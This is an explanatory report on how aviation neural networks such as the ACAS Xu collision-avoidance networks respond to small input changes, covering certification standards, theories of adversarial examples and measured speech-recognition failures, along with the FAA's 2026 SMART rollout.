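# Robustness of Neural Networks to Small Input Changes in Aviation, and the Detection of Unintended Outputs

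## What do neural networks do in aviation, and how is aviation software approved?

A neural network is a mathematical function with thousands or millions of adjustable constants, which a training program sets by working through examples. Aviation researchers have built neural networks to transcribe radio calls, forecast flight paths, find runways in camera images and choose evasive turns. A slight change to an input that a network handles correctly may change the output greatly, and a network is robust to the extent that this doesn't happen. Aviation authorities approve software by methods that suit code people write line by line but are poorly suited to trained networks.

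### How a network turns inputs into an output

A network takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image or the distance and speed of another aircraft. The numbers pass through a series of layers, and each layer consists of small units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a constant called a weight, adds up the products, adds one more constant called the bias, and applies a simple function to the sum. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive number alone and replaces a negative one with zero. For inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ the neuron computes

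$$h = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b).$$

With inputs 3 and 2, weights 0.5 and −1, and a bias of 0.2, the sum is −0.3 and the neuron outputs 0. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Without the ReLU, any number of layers would be equivalent to one linear formula.

The last layer usually gives one score for each possible answer, and the surrounding software picks the answer with the highest score (or the lowest, if lower scores are better). A network that predicts a quantity, such as an aircraft's altitude five minutes from now, outputs the number itself.

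Training starts from random weights. The training program runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the correct answer, and changes each weight slightly in the direction that would reduce the error. It repeats this, often for millions of examples. Developers of safety-related systems then normally freeze the weights, which makes the network deterministic, so the same input always gives the same output. Its errors in service therefore come from inputs that the training examples did not prepare it for, or from regions between the examples where the function takes an unexpected shape, and not from chance inside the software.

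### Four uses

Controllers give instructions by radio, and pilots repeat them back. Speech recognition networks turn this exchange into text, and other software extracts the callsign and the command, such as a descent to a given flight level. The software can then fill in the label beside the aircraft on the controller's screen, which the controller would otherwise update by hand. It can also detect when a pilot repeats the wrong altitude. In the HAAWAII project of 2020 to 2022, the German Aerospace Center (DLR) and its partners developed such functions with the British and Icelandic air navigation services, using recordings of their real radio traffic. Noise and accents vary widely on these frequencies, and a single misheard digit changes the instruction.

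Trajectory prediction estimates where an aircraft will be some minutes ahead, and conflict detection compares the predictions for two aircraft to see whether they will come too close to each other. Control centres already have conventional tools that do this using flight plans, radar positions and a physical model of the aircraft. Climbs are hard to predict this way because the ground system usually doesn't know the aircraft's weight or the thrust the crew has chosen. A neural network can instead learn typical climbs from past flights.

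Vision-based landing uses a camera and a neural network to locate the runway and work out the aircraft's position relative to it, without radio equipment on the ground. Airbus tested this on an A350 in a project called ATTOL, which ended in 2020. Airbus used about 450 of the project's more than 500 flights to collect video for developing the image recognition. Only six flights tested automatic take-offs and landings, with five of each per flight.

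The fourth use is collision avoidance, and it has become the standard test case for research on robustness.

### ACAS Xu and its 45 networks

ACAS X is a family of collision avoidance systems whose development the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has sponsored. The FAA regulates American aviation and also runs the country's air traffic control. ACAS Xu is the member of the family for uncrewed aircraft. In the version that researchers study, seven numbers describe an encounter with another aircraft, the intruder:

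- the range, meaning the distance to the intruder
- the angle to the intruder, measured from the aircraft's own heading
- the intruder's heading relative to that same heading
- the aircraft's own speed
- the intruder's speed
- the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation
- the previous advisory

The system issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second.

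The original design uses a lookup table, not a neural network. To build the table, its developers divided the possible encounters into a fine grid, modelled how an encounter might develop from each grid point, and scored every advisory there by its expected collisions and needless manoeuvres. The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for avionics hardware. Julian and colleagues (2016), in *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained neural networks to reproduce the table using far fewer numbers. They penalised errors most heavily when they would change the ranking of the advisories, since a small error in a score is harmless if the best advisory stays the best.

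The set of networks that later became the common test case has 45 members, one for each combination of nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation and five previous advisories. Each network takes the remaining five quantities as inputs and has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons, 300 in all, and five output scores. The scores are costs, so the lowest score determines the advisory. Each network has 13,305 weights and biases, and the whole set has about 600,000, which take up roughly 2.4 megabytes at four bytes each.

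These networks are attractive for research because they are small enough to analyze mathematically and because the table supplies a reference answer at every grid point, a reference that almost no other aviation network has. They are still research objects, since the industry standard for ACAS Xu, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2020, specifies tables.

### What is in service at the end of 2026

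As far as public documents show, neural networks for vision-based landing and for choosing avoidance manoeuvres are still in research and flight test. Speech recognition and learned trajectory prediction have gone further, into simulators and trials with air navigation services. AI in daily service is used mostly for planning rather than for separating aircraft. Flyways AI, a routing tool for airline dispatchers, is in use at Alaska Airlines and other carriers, according to KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026). Its developer, Air Space Intelligence, also builds the most prominent system of 2026, the FAA's Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART).

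The FAA began limited use of SMART around Washington on 21 September 2026. The software combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths and traffic volumes, to forecast congestion and suggest better routes and departure times. It is meant to cut delays, and FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* noted that it isn't meant to improve safety. People review each recommendation before it takes effect. According to AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, FAA specialists in Washington study the output and forward recommendations to the national command center in Virginia. The center passes them to individual facilities, where local managers decide whether to act. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

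It is unknown whether SMART contains a neural network. The FAA's fact sheet introducing the system, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, mentions "AI" without naming a type of model. In May 2026, FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told an airline conference that the agency had challenged three vendors to bring machine learning into the design (CAPA, *We've got a real opportunity to do something transformational with AI*, 2026). Machine learning includes neural networks, but also decision trees and statistical regression. In the same remarks, Bedford put the vendors' simulations of the airspace at "about a 96% confidence level" without explaining what the percentage measured. SMART is therefore good evidence of how an authority brings AI into air traffic management, but not of how neural networks behave.

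On 9 October 2026, more than two dozen House Democrats asked the FAA to pause the Washington trial. In their letter (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026), they asked which AI models SMART uses, how the FAA had validated them, and how the tool performs in severe weather, with degraded data or during an outage. The last question is about robustness. They also asked whether the FAA had signed a Safety Risk Management Document, its formal record of hazards and their treatment, and whether it had made an In-Service Decision before operational use began. The following week, most Democrats on the House transportation committee asked the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, to investigate (FedScoop, *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC*).

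The FAA went ahead and extended SMART to all 22 en route control centres in the country on 10 November, 50 days into a planned 90-day validation period. By then, according to FAA figures reported by AVweb, the system had helped 180 flights take a better route, saving each an average of 10 minutes and just under 80 gallons of fuel. That is fewer than four flights a day, and average savings don't show what happens when a data stream is wrong. In a second group letter, on 24 November, lawmakers asked what data the FAA had used for validation and what would keep air traffic control running if SMART failed, according to CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI*.

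A nationwide ground stop on 13 November, three days after the expansion, sharpened the dispute, but SMART does not appear to have caused the stop. AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout* reported that the FAA had ruled the system out as a contributor. Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026) reported Bedford's testimony that a contractor's router change on a faulty fibre line caused the stop by flooding the network with signals.

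At a House hearing on 1 December, Bedford said the FAA was still validating SMART with airlines. When a member pressed him on which benchmarks had shown the tool was ready to expand, he named none, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation*. He pointed instead to a safety officer the FAA had placed in the project and to SMART's separation from the systems controllers use. The controllers' union had told WWNO in September that it had taken no part in the tool's design, testing or implementation (*Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*, 2026).

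### How authorities approve conventional software

The separation that Bedford stressed matters because approval begins with the consequences of failure. Approval here means an aviation authority's acceptance of a product or ground system. For airborne equipment, engineers first ask what would happen to the aircraft if a function failed or malfunctioned, and they assign that effect to one of five severity classes. The class determines the development assurance level (DAL), which sets how rigorous the development must be.

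For large aircraft, regulators expect a catastrophic failure to be extremely improbable, usually defined as less than one per billion flight hours. Testing cannot demonstrate such a low rate for software, so authorities ask for disciplined development instead. The accepted way to show this is to follow DO-178C, issued in 2011 by RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE. The equivalent for ground systems, DO-278A, has six assurance levels (AL) rather than the five in DO-178C.

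| Worst effect of a failure | Airborne level | Structural coverage required | Nearest ground level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | DAL A | Statements, decisions and MC/DC | AL1 |
| Hazardous: large loss of safety margin, a few serious or fatal injuries | DAL B | Statements and decisions | AL2 |
| Major: significant loss of margin or rise in crew workload | DAL C | Statements | AL3 |
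| Minor: slight loss of margin | DAL D | None | AL5 |
| No safety effect | DAL E | None | AL6 |

AL4 has no airborne equivalent and lies between DAL C and DAL D. Some European providers instead use software assurance levels (SWAL) 1 to 4 from another EUROCAE document, ED-153, where 1 is again the strictest. For ground systems, the severity classes describe effects on traffic, ranging from accidents, through serious and lesser incidents, to no immediate effect.

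Under DO-178C, developers write high-level requirements for the software, refine them into low-level requirements, and write code from those. At the stricter levels, they must be able to trace every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and every piece of code back to a requirement that explains why it exists.

Structural coverage analysis then checks how thoroughly the tests exercise the code. The developers run all the tests that they derived from the requirements and record which parts of the code ran. Statement coverage requires every statement to run at least once, and decision coverage also requires every decision to come out both true and false. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) further requires the tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, an alert might sound if the range is below five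 miles *and* the aircraft are converging *and* neither is on the ground. MC/DC needs at least four tests for these three conditions: one in which all of them hold, and one for each condition in which only that condition fails. If some code never runs, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there, so coverage analysis guards against functions that nobody asked for.

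Ground systems often get a lower level because a person checks the software's output before it affects an aircraft. Several reviewers must approve a route suggestion from SMART before any flight follows it, so it is reasonable to assign a lower severity to a poor suggestion. This reasoning holds only to the extent that the reviewers actually check the suggestions. In their October letter, the lawmakers cited research on automation bias, the tendency of people to accept what a machine recommends, especially when they are overworked.

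### Why traces and coverage say little about a trained network

Suppose a developer wants approval for one of the ACAS Xu networks by this route. The code is short and repeats the same few operations layer after layer: multiplying, adding and replacing negatives with zero. Each line traces to a requirement such as "multiply the input vector by the weight matrix". But the behaviour that matters for safety, when to turn and which way, depends on the 13,305 constants, none of which implements a requirement of its own. Changing one weight shifts the scores slightly across a broad range of encounters. If an inspector asks why a certain weight is 0.37 rather than 0.41, the developer can only answer that training produced that value.

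Coverage fails even more plainly. A single test, one encounter with five input values, runs every line of the code and computes all 300 neurons. Some of the neurons' sums will normally be positive and others negative, so the test also takes the ReLU decision both ways and achieves full statement and decision coverage. In a conventional program, that would mean the tests had visited every case the programmer distinguished, but here it means only that the arithmetic ran.

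A stricter measure could require each neuron to be positive in at least one test and zero in another. A modest set of varied encounters will achieve this for nearly all neurons. However, the output depends on which neurons are on together, and 300 neurons have $2^{300}$ on-off combinations, about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Most of these can never occur for any real input, but those that can are still far too many to test individually. The conventional checks are still useful because a bug in the matrix code is as dangerous as a bug anywhere else. But they don't examine the learned behaviour, so regulators and standards groups are drafting separate rules for machine learning.

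### Four terms

A *perturbation* is a change to a model's input caused by noise, error, conditions or deliberate action. At the December hearing, Bedford described a storm that moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed, and nineteen flights bound for Reagan National Airport had to divert. If a model took that picture as input, the difference between the displayed storm and the real one would be a perturbation. A small radar error in the measured distance to an intruder aircraft is also a perturbation.

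The *operational design domain* (ODD) is the declared range of conditions and input values that a developer designs a model for. The ACAS Xu networks accept distances to another aircraft of up to 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) and speeds for their own aircraft between 100 and 1,200 feet per second. A drone using the networks is outside that domain when it hovers, which software can detect by comparing its speed with the lower limit.

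An *out-of-distribution input* is unlike the data on which the developers trained and tested the model. Checking that each input value is within its permitted limits may not detect it. For example, developers might declare that a landing system's domain covers all paved runways in daylight, even though its training set has no pictures of snow. A snow-covered runway at noon would then be inside the declared domain but outside the distribution, and the data would not support using the system there. Every value in the image would still be within its permitted limits.

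An *unintended output* is an output that violates the system's requirements even though the code runs as written. For example, the network produces an unintended output if it gives "clear of conflict" the lowest of the five scores when an intruder is nearby, straight ahead and approaching. Debugging would not find an error in the code, because every multiplication was correct.

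## Why can a small input change alter a model's output?

An ACAS Xu network computes five scores that vary continuously with its inputs, and the system selects the advisory with the lowest score. A small input change can make a different score the lowest, so two encounters that differ by a foot of range can lead to different turns. A network that picks a word in a radio call or decides whether an image contains a runway can switch outputs in the same way. To distinguish correct switches from dangerous ones, engineers first need to specify exactly which input changes should not alter the model's output.

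### Local robustness

*Local robustness* is a property of a model at one particular input, $x$. The model is locally robust there if its output stays acceptable for every input $x'$ within a chosen distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$. For a classifier, "acceptable" usually means "the same answer". If $s_k$ is the score for answer $k$ and the highest score wins, the condition is

$$\arg\max_k s_k(x') = \arg\max_k s_k(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \lVert x'-x\rVert \le \varepsilon,$$

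where arg max means the answer with the highest score. A network that predicts a quantity (a regression model) will nearly always change its output a little, so the condition includes a tolerance $\delta$:

$$|f(x')-f(x)| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \lVert x'-x\rVert \le \varepsilon.$$

A developer might require, for example, that a forecast altitude move by no more than 300 feet when the measured speed changes by up to 5 knots. This condition is demanding because it must hold for every such change, so a single counterexample would refute it even after a million successful tests.

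The double bars stand for a norm, which expresses the size of a change to many inputs as a single number. The *maximum norm* is the largest change to any one input. The *Euclidean norm* is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If 1,000 inputs each change by 0.01, the maximum norm is 0.01 and the Euclidean norm is about 0.32. Changing only one input, by 0.32, gives the same Euclidean norm but a maximum norm 32 times larger. The maximum norm is the natural choice when each sensor has its own tolerance.

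Neither norm is very meaningful unless the inputs are in comparable units. The ACAS Xu networks scale each input so that its permitted values span about one unit. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2019) used 900 robustness queries on these networks, 20 for each of the 45. Each query started from an encounter where one advisory was strongly preferred and checked whether another could rank above it within an arbitrarily chosen distance of 0.1. If that 0.1 is in scaled units, it allows the range to change by about 6,000 feet and each angle by 36 degrees, which are not small changes. Judging whether an $\varepsilon$ is small therefore requires converting it back into feet and degrees.

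### Small changes that add up

Suppose a score is a weighted sum of 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, and each input changes by 0.01. If someone chooses the direction of each change to match the sign of the input's weight, every input adds 0.001 and the score rises by 1.0. If the directions are random, most of the contributions cancel. The sum of $n$ equal steps with random signs is typically about $\sqrt{n}$ times the size of one step, so the score shifts by about $0.001 \times \sqrt{1000}$, or 0.03.

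*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a general formula for how far small input changes can shift a linear score. If the score has $n$ inputs with weights of average size $m$, and each input moves by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by $\varepsilon m n$. If each input moves in a random direction instead, and the weights are equal in size, the score typically shifts by about $\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$. The worst case is then about $\sqrt{n}$ times the typical case, and this ratio is smaller when the weights are unequal.

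| Inputs | Shift with chosen signs | Typical shift with random signs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (an ACAS Xu network) | 0.005 | 0.0022 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.032 | 32 |
| 150,528 (a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels) | 151 | 0.39 | 388 |

A model can tolerate sensor noise and still fail badly under deliberate interference because random noise rarely shifts every input in the direction that does the most harm. With five inputs, one random draw in 32 does this, so random tests soon find the worst case, but with 1,000 inputs the chance is one in $2^{1000}$, and random testing will almost certainly never find it. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) found that, for a linear classifier with 2,500 inputs, random noise had to be at least 15 times larger than a deliberately chosen change to alter the answer.

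Real disturbances often fall between random noise and the worst case, because a dirty lens or a patch of fog affects many pixels together. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) analyzed the worst change possible within $m$ randomly selected directions out of $d$. For a linear classifier, such a change must be about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times the size of the true worst case to alter the answer. If $m$ is just 1% of $d$, this factor is only 10, so a little structure in the noise removes much of the protection that randomness gives.

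### The dispute over image networks

Goodfellow and his colleagues argued that a deep network, though not a single weighted sum, behaves enough like one for the same arithmetic to apply. Their attack uses the *gradient*, which lists how fast an output changes as each input changes. It computes the gradient of the training error and, in a single step, moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction increases that error. On handwritten digits with brightness from 0 to 1 and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.25, a maxout network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Training the network on random noise of the same size made little difference, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise. A change of 0.25 is large, but the digits remain readable. On a photograph, they changed the answer of a much bigger network with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.007,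 about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

The success of such a crude attack is good evidence that small changes add up, but weaker evidence that networks are close to linear. A ReLU network consists of many flat pieces joined at creases, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined how densely these pieces lie along a line. The original image and its adversarial version lay on different pieces, and the attack direction crossed more creases than a random direction did. These results refute the strict version of the linear account, but a looser version could still hold, since a path can cross many creases without its overall slope changing much. However, attacks that recompute the gradient after every small step work better than the one-step attack, which suggests that the creases matter too.

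*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) offered a different explanation, based on the *decision boundary*, the set of inputs where two answers tie. Training images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. Training does little to control the boundary's slope in the directions with little variation, so the boundary can tilt until it passes very close to the data while still separating the training examples correctly.

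*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) looks for the cause in the data. It defines a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number. For two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, that is, if $\mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)] > 0$. A feature is robustly useful if this average stays positive even when an adversary makes the worst permitted change to each input. Many patterns in images, such as faint textures that people don't notice, are useful but not robust. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so the network learns these patterns along with the visible ones, and an attacker can change the output by altering them slightly.

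To test this, they changed each training image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to a wrong class, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, the new training set looked mislabelled throughout. They trained a fresh network on it and tested that network on normal, correctly labelled images. If the changes carried no information about the classes, the network should have done no better than guessing. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with ten classes in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got 62.0% accuracy when the wrong labels were random. Accuracy was still 33.4% when each class always received the next class's label, so that everything visible pointed to the wrong answer, which shows that the invisible patterns carry information about the correct class.

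Fragile patterns in the data do not explain every adversarial image, though. Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of a network from different random starting weights and checked whether an adversarial image made for the original also swayed the copies. An image that did probably used a pattern that all the networks had learned, while one that didn't exploited a quirk of the original's weights. When the attack could change each pixel by at most 1/255 of the brightness range, 64% of the successful images had little effect on the copies. At 8/255, that share fell to 0.2%. The attacks that relied on quirks were also fragile. Mild cropping, rotation and colour changes restored the correct answer about 86% of the time in a set of images built to fool only the original network. A second network trained on the same data may catch the quirks when used as a cross-check, but it is likely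 to share the fragile patterns.

A third group of theories starts from geometry. *Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) describes an artificial task in which each point lies on one of two concentric spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier must decide which. The classes never overlap, but on a sphere in many dimensions, even a small region is close to most points. In 10,000 dimensions, two random points on the sphere of radius 1 are about 1.4 apart, yet any region covering a thousandth of the surface lies within about 0.03 of at least half of all points. A classifier that errs on 0.1% of the sphere therefore has an error very near most of the points it classifies correctly. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) extends this kind of argument to images, assuming that the images of each class are spread out fairly evenly rather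 than packed into tiny regions.

These theorems don't rule out robust classifiers. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) constructed a nearly perfect robust classifier for the spheres, though it is very hard to train standard networks to be that robust when the dimension is high. The theorems' assumption about images also fails. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, estimated the volume that each class of real images occupies and found it so small that the theoretical bound gives no useful limit. Although the proof doesn't apply, the trend it predicts appeared when they trained 192 networks on the same pictures at four resolutions. As the pictures went from 64 to 400 pixels across, the mean squared change per pixel needed for attacks to succeed 90% of the time against the most robust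 networks fell by a factor of between 6 and more than 20.

The choice of norm affects this result. The larger pictures have 39 times as many inputs, so the total Euclidean length of the change grew in all three datasets, and a limit on total length would have given the opposite impression. The change per pixel is the fairer comparison because distances between the pictures grow in the same way. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues do not determine whether the cause is geometry or network design.

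Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, collected inputs that a network assigned to a class with more than 90% confidence and counted the directions in which these inputs varied appreciably. For small colour images with 3,072 values each, the region that an ordinary network confidently classified as "cat" extended in about 3,060 directions, while real images of a class vary in only 10 to 20. Nearly all of the region looks like noise to a person. Because it extends in so many directions, the region is close to every possible input, including pictures of dogs and aircraft. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had smaller regions, with about 250 directions for the best. This is a correlation, and robust training could produce both the robustness and the smaller regions without one causing the other.

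Another proposal is that networks are vulnerable because they store more features than they have neurons, which forces the features to overlap. An attacker can activate many overlapping features slightly, and their interference adds up, much as in the sum of 1,000 inputs. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) provides some causal evidence for this, mostly from toy models. In a model with 100 features and 20 neurons, vulnerability generally rose with the overlap, and training against attacks reduced the overlap. In a real image network, Gorton and Lewis could test only the effect of this training, and had to infer the overlap.

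Salvatore and colleagues conclude that researchers have not reached a consensus, which seems right. The explanations conflict less than one would expect from their titles. The linear argument explains how tiny changes add up, while the work on features explains why a network has weights that an attacker can exploit. Several of these causes may affect a landing system with a camera at the same time.

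### Why networks with five inputs also fail

Most of this explains little about ACAS Xu, whose networks have only five inputs. Within any one linear piece, such a network is a weighted sum of five terms, so the worst input change alters the output at most 2.2 times as much as a typical change of the same size. A steep piece can still produce a large jump, but ordinary noise would then often produce one nearly as large. Two other causes matter more for ACAS Xu.

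One reason is that many inputs lie close to a decision boundary, which the network puts in slightly the wrong place. Suppose the scores for "clear of conflict" and "weak left" are equal at a certain range, and the gap between them changes by 0.001 per foot. If the network's estimate of the gap is off by 0.2, it switches advisories 200 feet too early or too late. A network with nearly correct scores can therefore give the wrong advisory throughout that 200-foot band.

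The other cause is poor interpolation. The lookup table fixes the costs at grid points, and training on those points doesn't directly control what happens between them. Let $r$ run from 0 at one grid point to 1 at the next, and suppose that the correct advisory is cheaper than its nearest rival by 1 all the way along. Three ReLU neurons can add the following to its cost:

$$20\max(0,\,r-0.4)\;-\;40\max(0,\,r-0.5)\;+\;20\max(0,\,r-0.6).$$

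The bump is zero up to 0.4, rises to 2 at the midpoint and returns to zero at 0.6. The network selects the rival output between 0.45 and 0.55, yet it matches the table exactly at both grid points. The training error there is zero, so training doesn't penalize the bump. Networks are usually smoother than this, but training doesn't guarantee it.

*DeepSafe* (2017) found errors near the boundaries. It grouped about 2.7 million labelled inputs of one ACAS Xu network into clusters that each had a single advisory, and used the Reluplex solver to search inside the clusters for inputs that produced a different one. The solver found such inputs in six clusters. Experts on ACAS Xu accepted these errors as genuine but described them as "small-range or border cases" that were not crucial. Their opinion is reassuring about those six clusters, but it covers only one of the 45 networks.

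### How far an input can safely move

Whatever the cause of a jump, two quantities determine a distance within which it can't happen. The *margin* is the gap between the winning score and a rival's score. The *Lipschitz constant*, $L$, is the largest amount by which that gap can change per unit of distance, anywhere in the region of interest. If $g(x)$ is the margin at $x$, then for every $x'$ within $\varepsilon$

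$$g(x') \;\ge\; g(x) - L\,\lVert x'-x\rVert \;\ge\; g(x) - L\varepsilon .$$

The right-hand side is positive, and the winner stays ahead, as long as

$$\varepsilon < \frac{g(x)}{L}.$$

With several rivals, the smallest of these distances is the safe radius.

Suppose the margin is the earlier weighted sum of 1,000 inputs, and its value is now 0.5. In the maximum norm, $L$ is the sum of the sizes of the weights, which is 100, so the safe radius is 0.005. This radius is exact, as it is for any linear score, because moving every input by 0.005 in the worst direction reduces the margin to zero. In the Euclidean norm, $L$ is about 3.16 and the radius is about 0.158, which is the Euclidean length of that same move.

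For a network, the safe radius is usually smaller than the distance needed to change the output. In the example with the bump, the margin is 1 and the steepest slope is 20, which gives a safe radius of 0.05. Starting from $r = 0.4$, the advisory flips after exactly that distance, but from $r = 0.3$ it flips only after 0.15. The gradient alone would be misleading at $r = 0.3$, where the slope of the margin is zero despite the bump ahead, because a gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of a point.

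Finding $L$ is hard. A developer can calculate an upper limit by multiplying together the most that each layer can stretch a distance, but the layers seldom all stretch the same direction by their maximum, so this limit can be far larger than $L$. An ACAS Xu network has seven sets of weights, and if each could stretch a distance threefold, the product would be 2,187. With a margin of 0.6, the guaranteed radius would be 0.00027 in scaled units, or about 17 feet of range. If the true constant near that encounter were 12, the radius would be 0.05, or about 3,000 feet. Developers can train a network to keep $L$ small, and they can use proof methods to calculate tighter limits for a particular region.

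### An advisory has to change somewhere

No useful collision avoidance system can be locally robust at every input. If two encounters less than $2\varepsilon$ apart need different advisories, the point halfway between them is within $\varepsilon$ of both, so robustness at both would require two advisories at that point. A network that always answers "clear of conflict" avoids this problem, but it is useless. For ACAS Xu, *Relaxing Local Robustness* (2021) measured a separation of about 0.02 between the classes in a sample of random encounters labelled by an existing network, and therefore set $\varepsilon$ to 0.01. That gap is a result of sampling, because the regions for neighbouring advisories touch and a larger sample would contain closer pairs.

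Whether a jump counts as an error depends on the definition. Write $f$ for the network's answer and $c$ for the correct one. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues list three definitions of an adversarial example in use:

- The answer changes: $f(x') \ne f(x)$.
- The answer is wrong for the new input: $f(x') \ne c(x')$.
- The answer is wrong for the original input: $f(x') \ne c(x)$.

Some definitions of an error compare the network's new answer with the original input, and others compare it with the changed input. For photographs, both give nearly the same results, because a faint change doesn't turn a cat into a dog. Near a boundary between advisories, they differ. Suppose the table switches from "clear of conflict" to "weak left" at 20,000 feet, and the network does the same. If the range drops from 20,100 to 19,900 feet, the network correctly changes its answer, but only the definitions that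 use the original input count this as an error.

The correct advisory depends on why the input changed. If the intruder really has come closer, the correct advisory is the one for 19,900 feet. If the intruder is still at 20,100 feet and the sensor is wrong, the correct advisory is still "clear of conflict", and even a network that reproduces the table perfectly will give the wrong one. This mistake matters little, because the two advisories have nearly equal expected costs so close to the point where the advisory changes.

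Checking how much worse an advisory scores is therefore a better test than checking whether it stays the same. A developer can accept an advisory if the table scores it within a stated amount of the best one for the true encounter. A slightly early weak turn then passes, while a switch from strong left to strong right fails if the table rates the right turn as much worse. The test also exposes a small pocket of bad advice inside a region where the table is steady. Sampling can miss such a pocket, but a ReLU network's scores are piecewise linear along any straight line through the input space. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* used this property to calculate exactly where an ACAS Xu advisory changes along such a line.

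## What failures have been measured in aviation models?

Researchers have measured failures of aviation models on recorded radio calls, in simulated traffic and on images of runways. None of these failures was an accident or incident in service. Service history provides little evidence yet, because networks that choose manoeuvres or guide landings are still in research and flight test.

Many papers use "robustness" for both small perturbations and large shifts in conditions. A slight change in brightness is a small perturbation. It doesn't move the runway, so it should barely change the network's output. Fog or an unfamiliar accent is a large shift, and a model that fails there may simply have had no similar training examples. More training data may fix a failure in fog, but it won't necessarily stop a network's output from changing sharply when the brightness changes slightly.

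### Speech recognition: accent, speed and noise

From May 2022 to May 2024, Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis studied how developers could show that a trained model is fit for approval. They did this work, the MLEAP project, for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), and their results appear in EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024). One test case was the transcription of air traffic radio. *MLEAP*, the project's executive summary by Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, gives the goal as a word error rate of 10% regardless of noise, accent and speech rate.

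The word error rate compares the transcript with the words actually spoken. If the software substitutes $S$ words, deletes $D$ and inserts $I$, and the speaker said $N$ words, then

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}.$$

Airbus had built its model with Kaldi, a speech recognition toolkit, and trained it on recordings from French airports. In this model, a neural network estimates which sound each short slice of audio contains, and a conventional search then finds the most probable sequence of words. The consortium compared the model with two versions of wav2vec 2.0, a network with more than 314 million parameters that works directly on the sound wave. The consortium tested all the models on Airbus recordings held back from training and on ATCO2, a public set of 560 recordings, just over an hour in total, with Czech, Slovak, German, French and Australian accents.

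| Model | Word error rate, Airbus recordings | Word error rate, ATCO2 |
|---|---|---|
| Kaldi | 11.43% | 91.05% |
| wav2vec 2.0, version 1 | 43.70% | 45.54% |
| Version 1 after further training on Airbus recordings | 15.13% | 28.75% |
| wav2vec 2.0, version 2 | 34.63% | 36.27% |
| Version 2 after further training on Airbus recordings | 14.76% | 29.85% |

The Kaldi model nearly met the target on familiar recordings and failed almost completely on the others. Accents, recording equipment and the names of airports, waypoints and airlines all changed together, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Further training on the French recordings, without any from ATCO2, also lowered the larger models' error rates on ATCO2, though these were still almost three times the target. Some of what the models learned must have carried over, perhaps the sound of real radio traffic.

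The consortium then tested the Kaldi model on ATCOSIM, a set of simulated control sessions with almost no background noise. It used 200 recordings for each of three accents and found average word error rates of 90.9% for German speakers, 87.8% for Swiss German speakers and 90.2% for Swiss French speakers. Radio noise can't explain these failures, since the recordings were so clean. Because the model got nearly every word wrong, the spread of three percentage points is weak evidence that it handles any of these accents better than the others.

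To test the effect of speech rate, the consortium shortened 3,595 recordings in steps of 5% and ran them through both kinds of model. Both performed relatively well until the recordings were 25% shorter, equivalent to speech a third faster. Beyond that point, the Kaldi model deteriorated faster than wav2vec. This experiment is closer to a controlled perturbation than the accent tests, since the speaker, words and equipment stay the same. But a person who talks quickly also runs words together, which speeding up a recording doesn't reproduce. Presenting its results at a conference of EASA (2024), the consortium said that a speech-rate test alone was insufficient to assess robustness.

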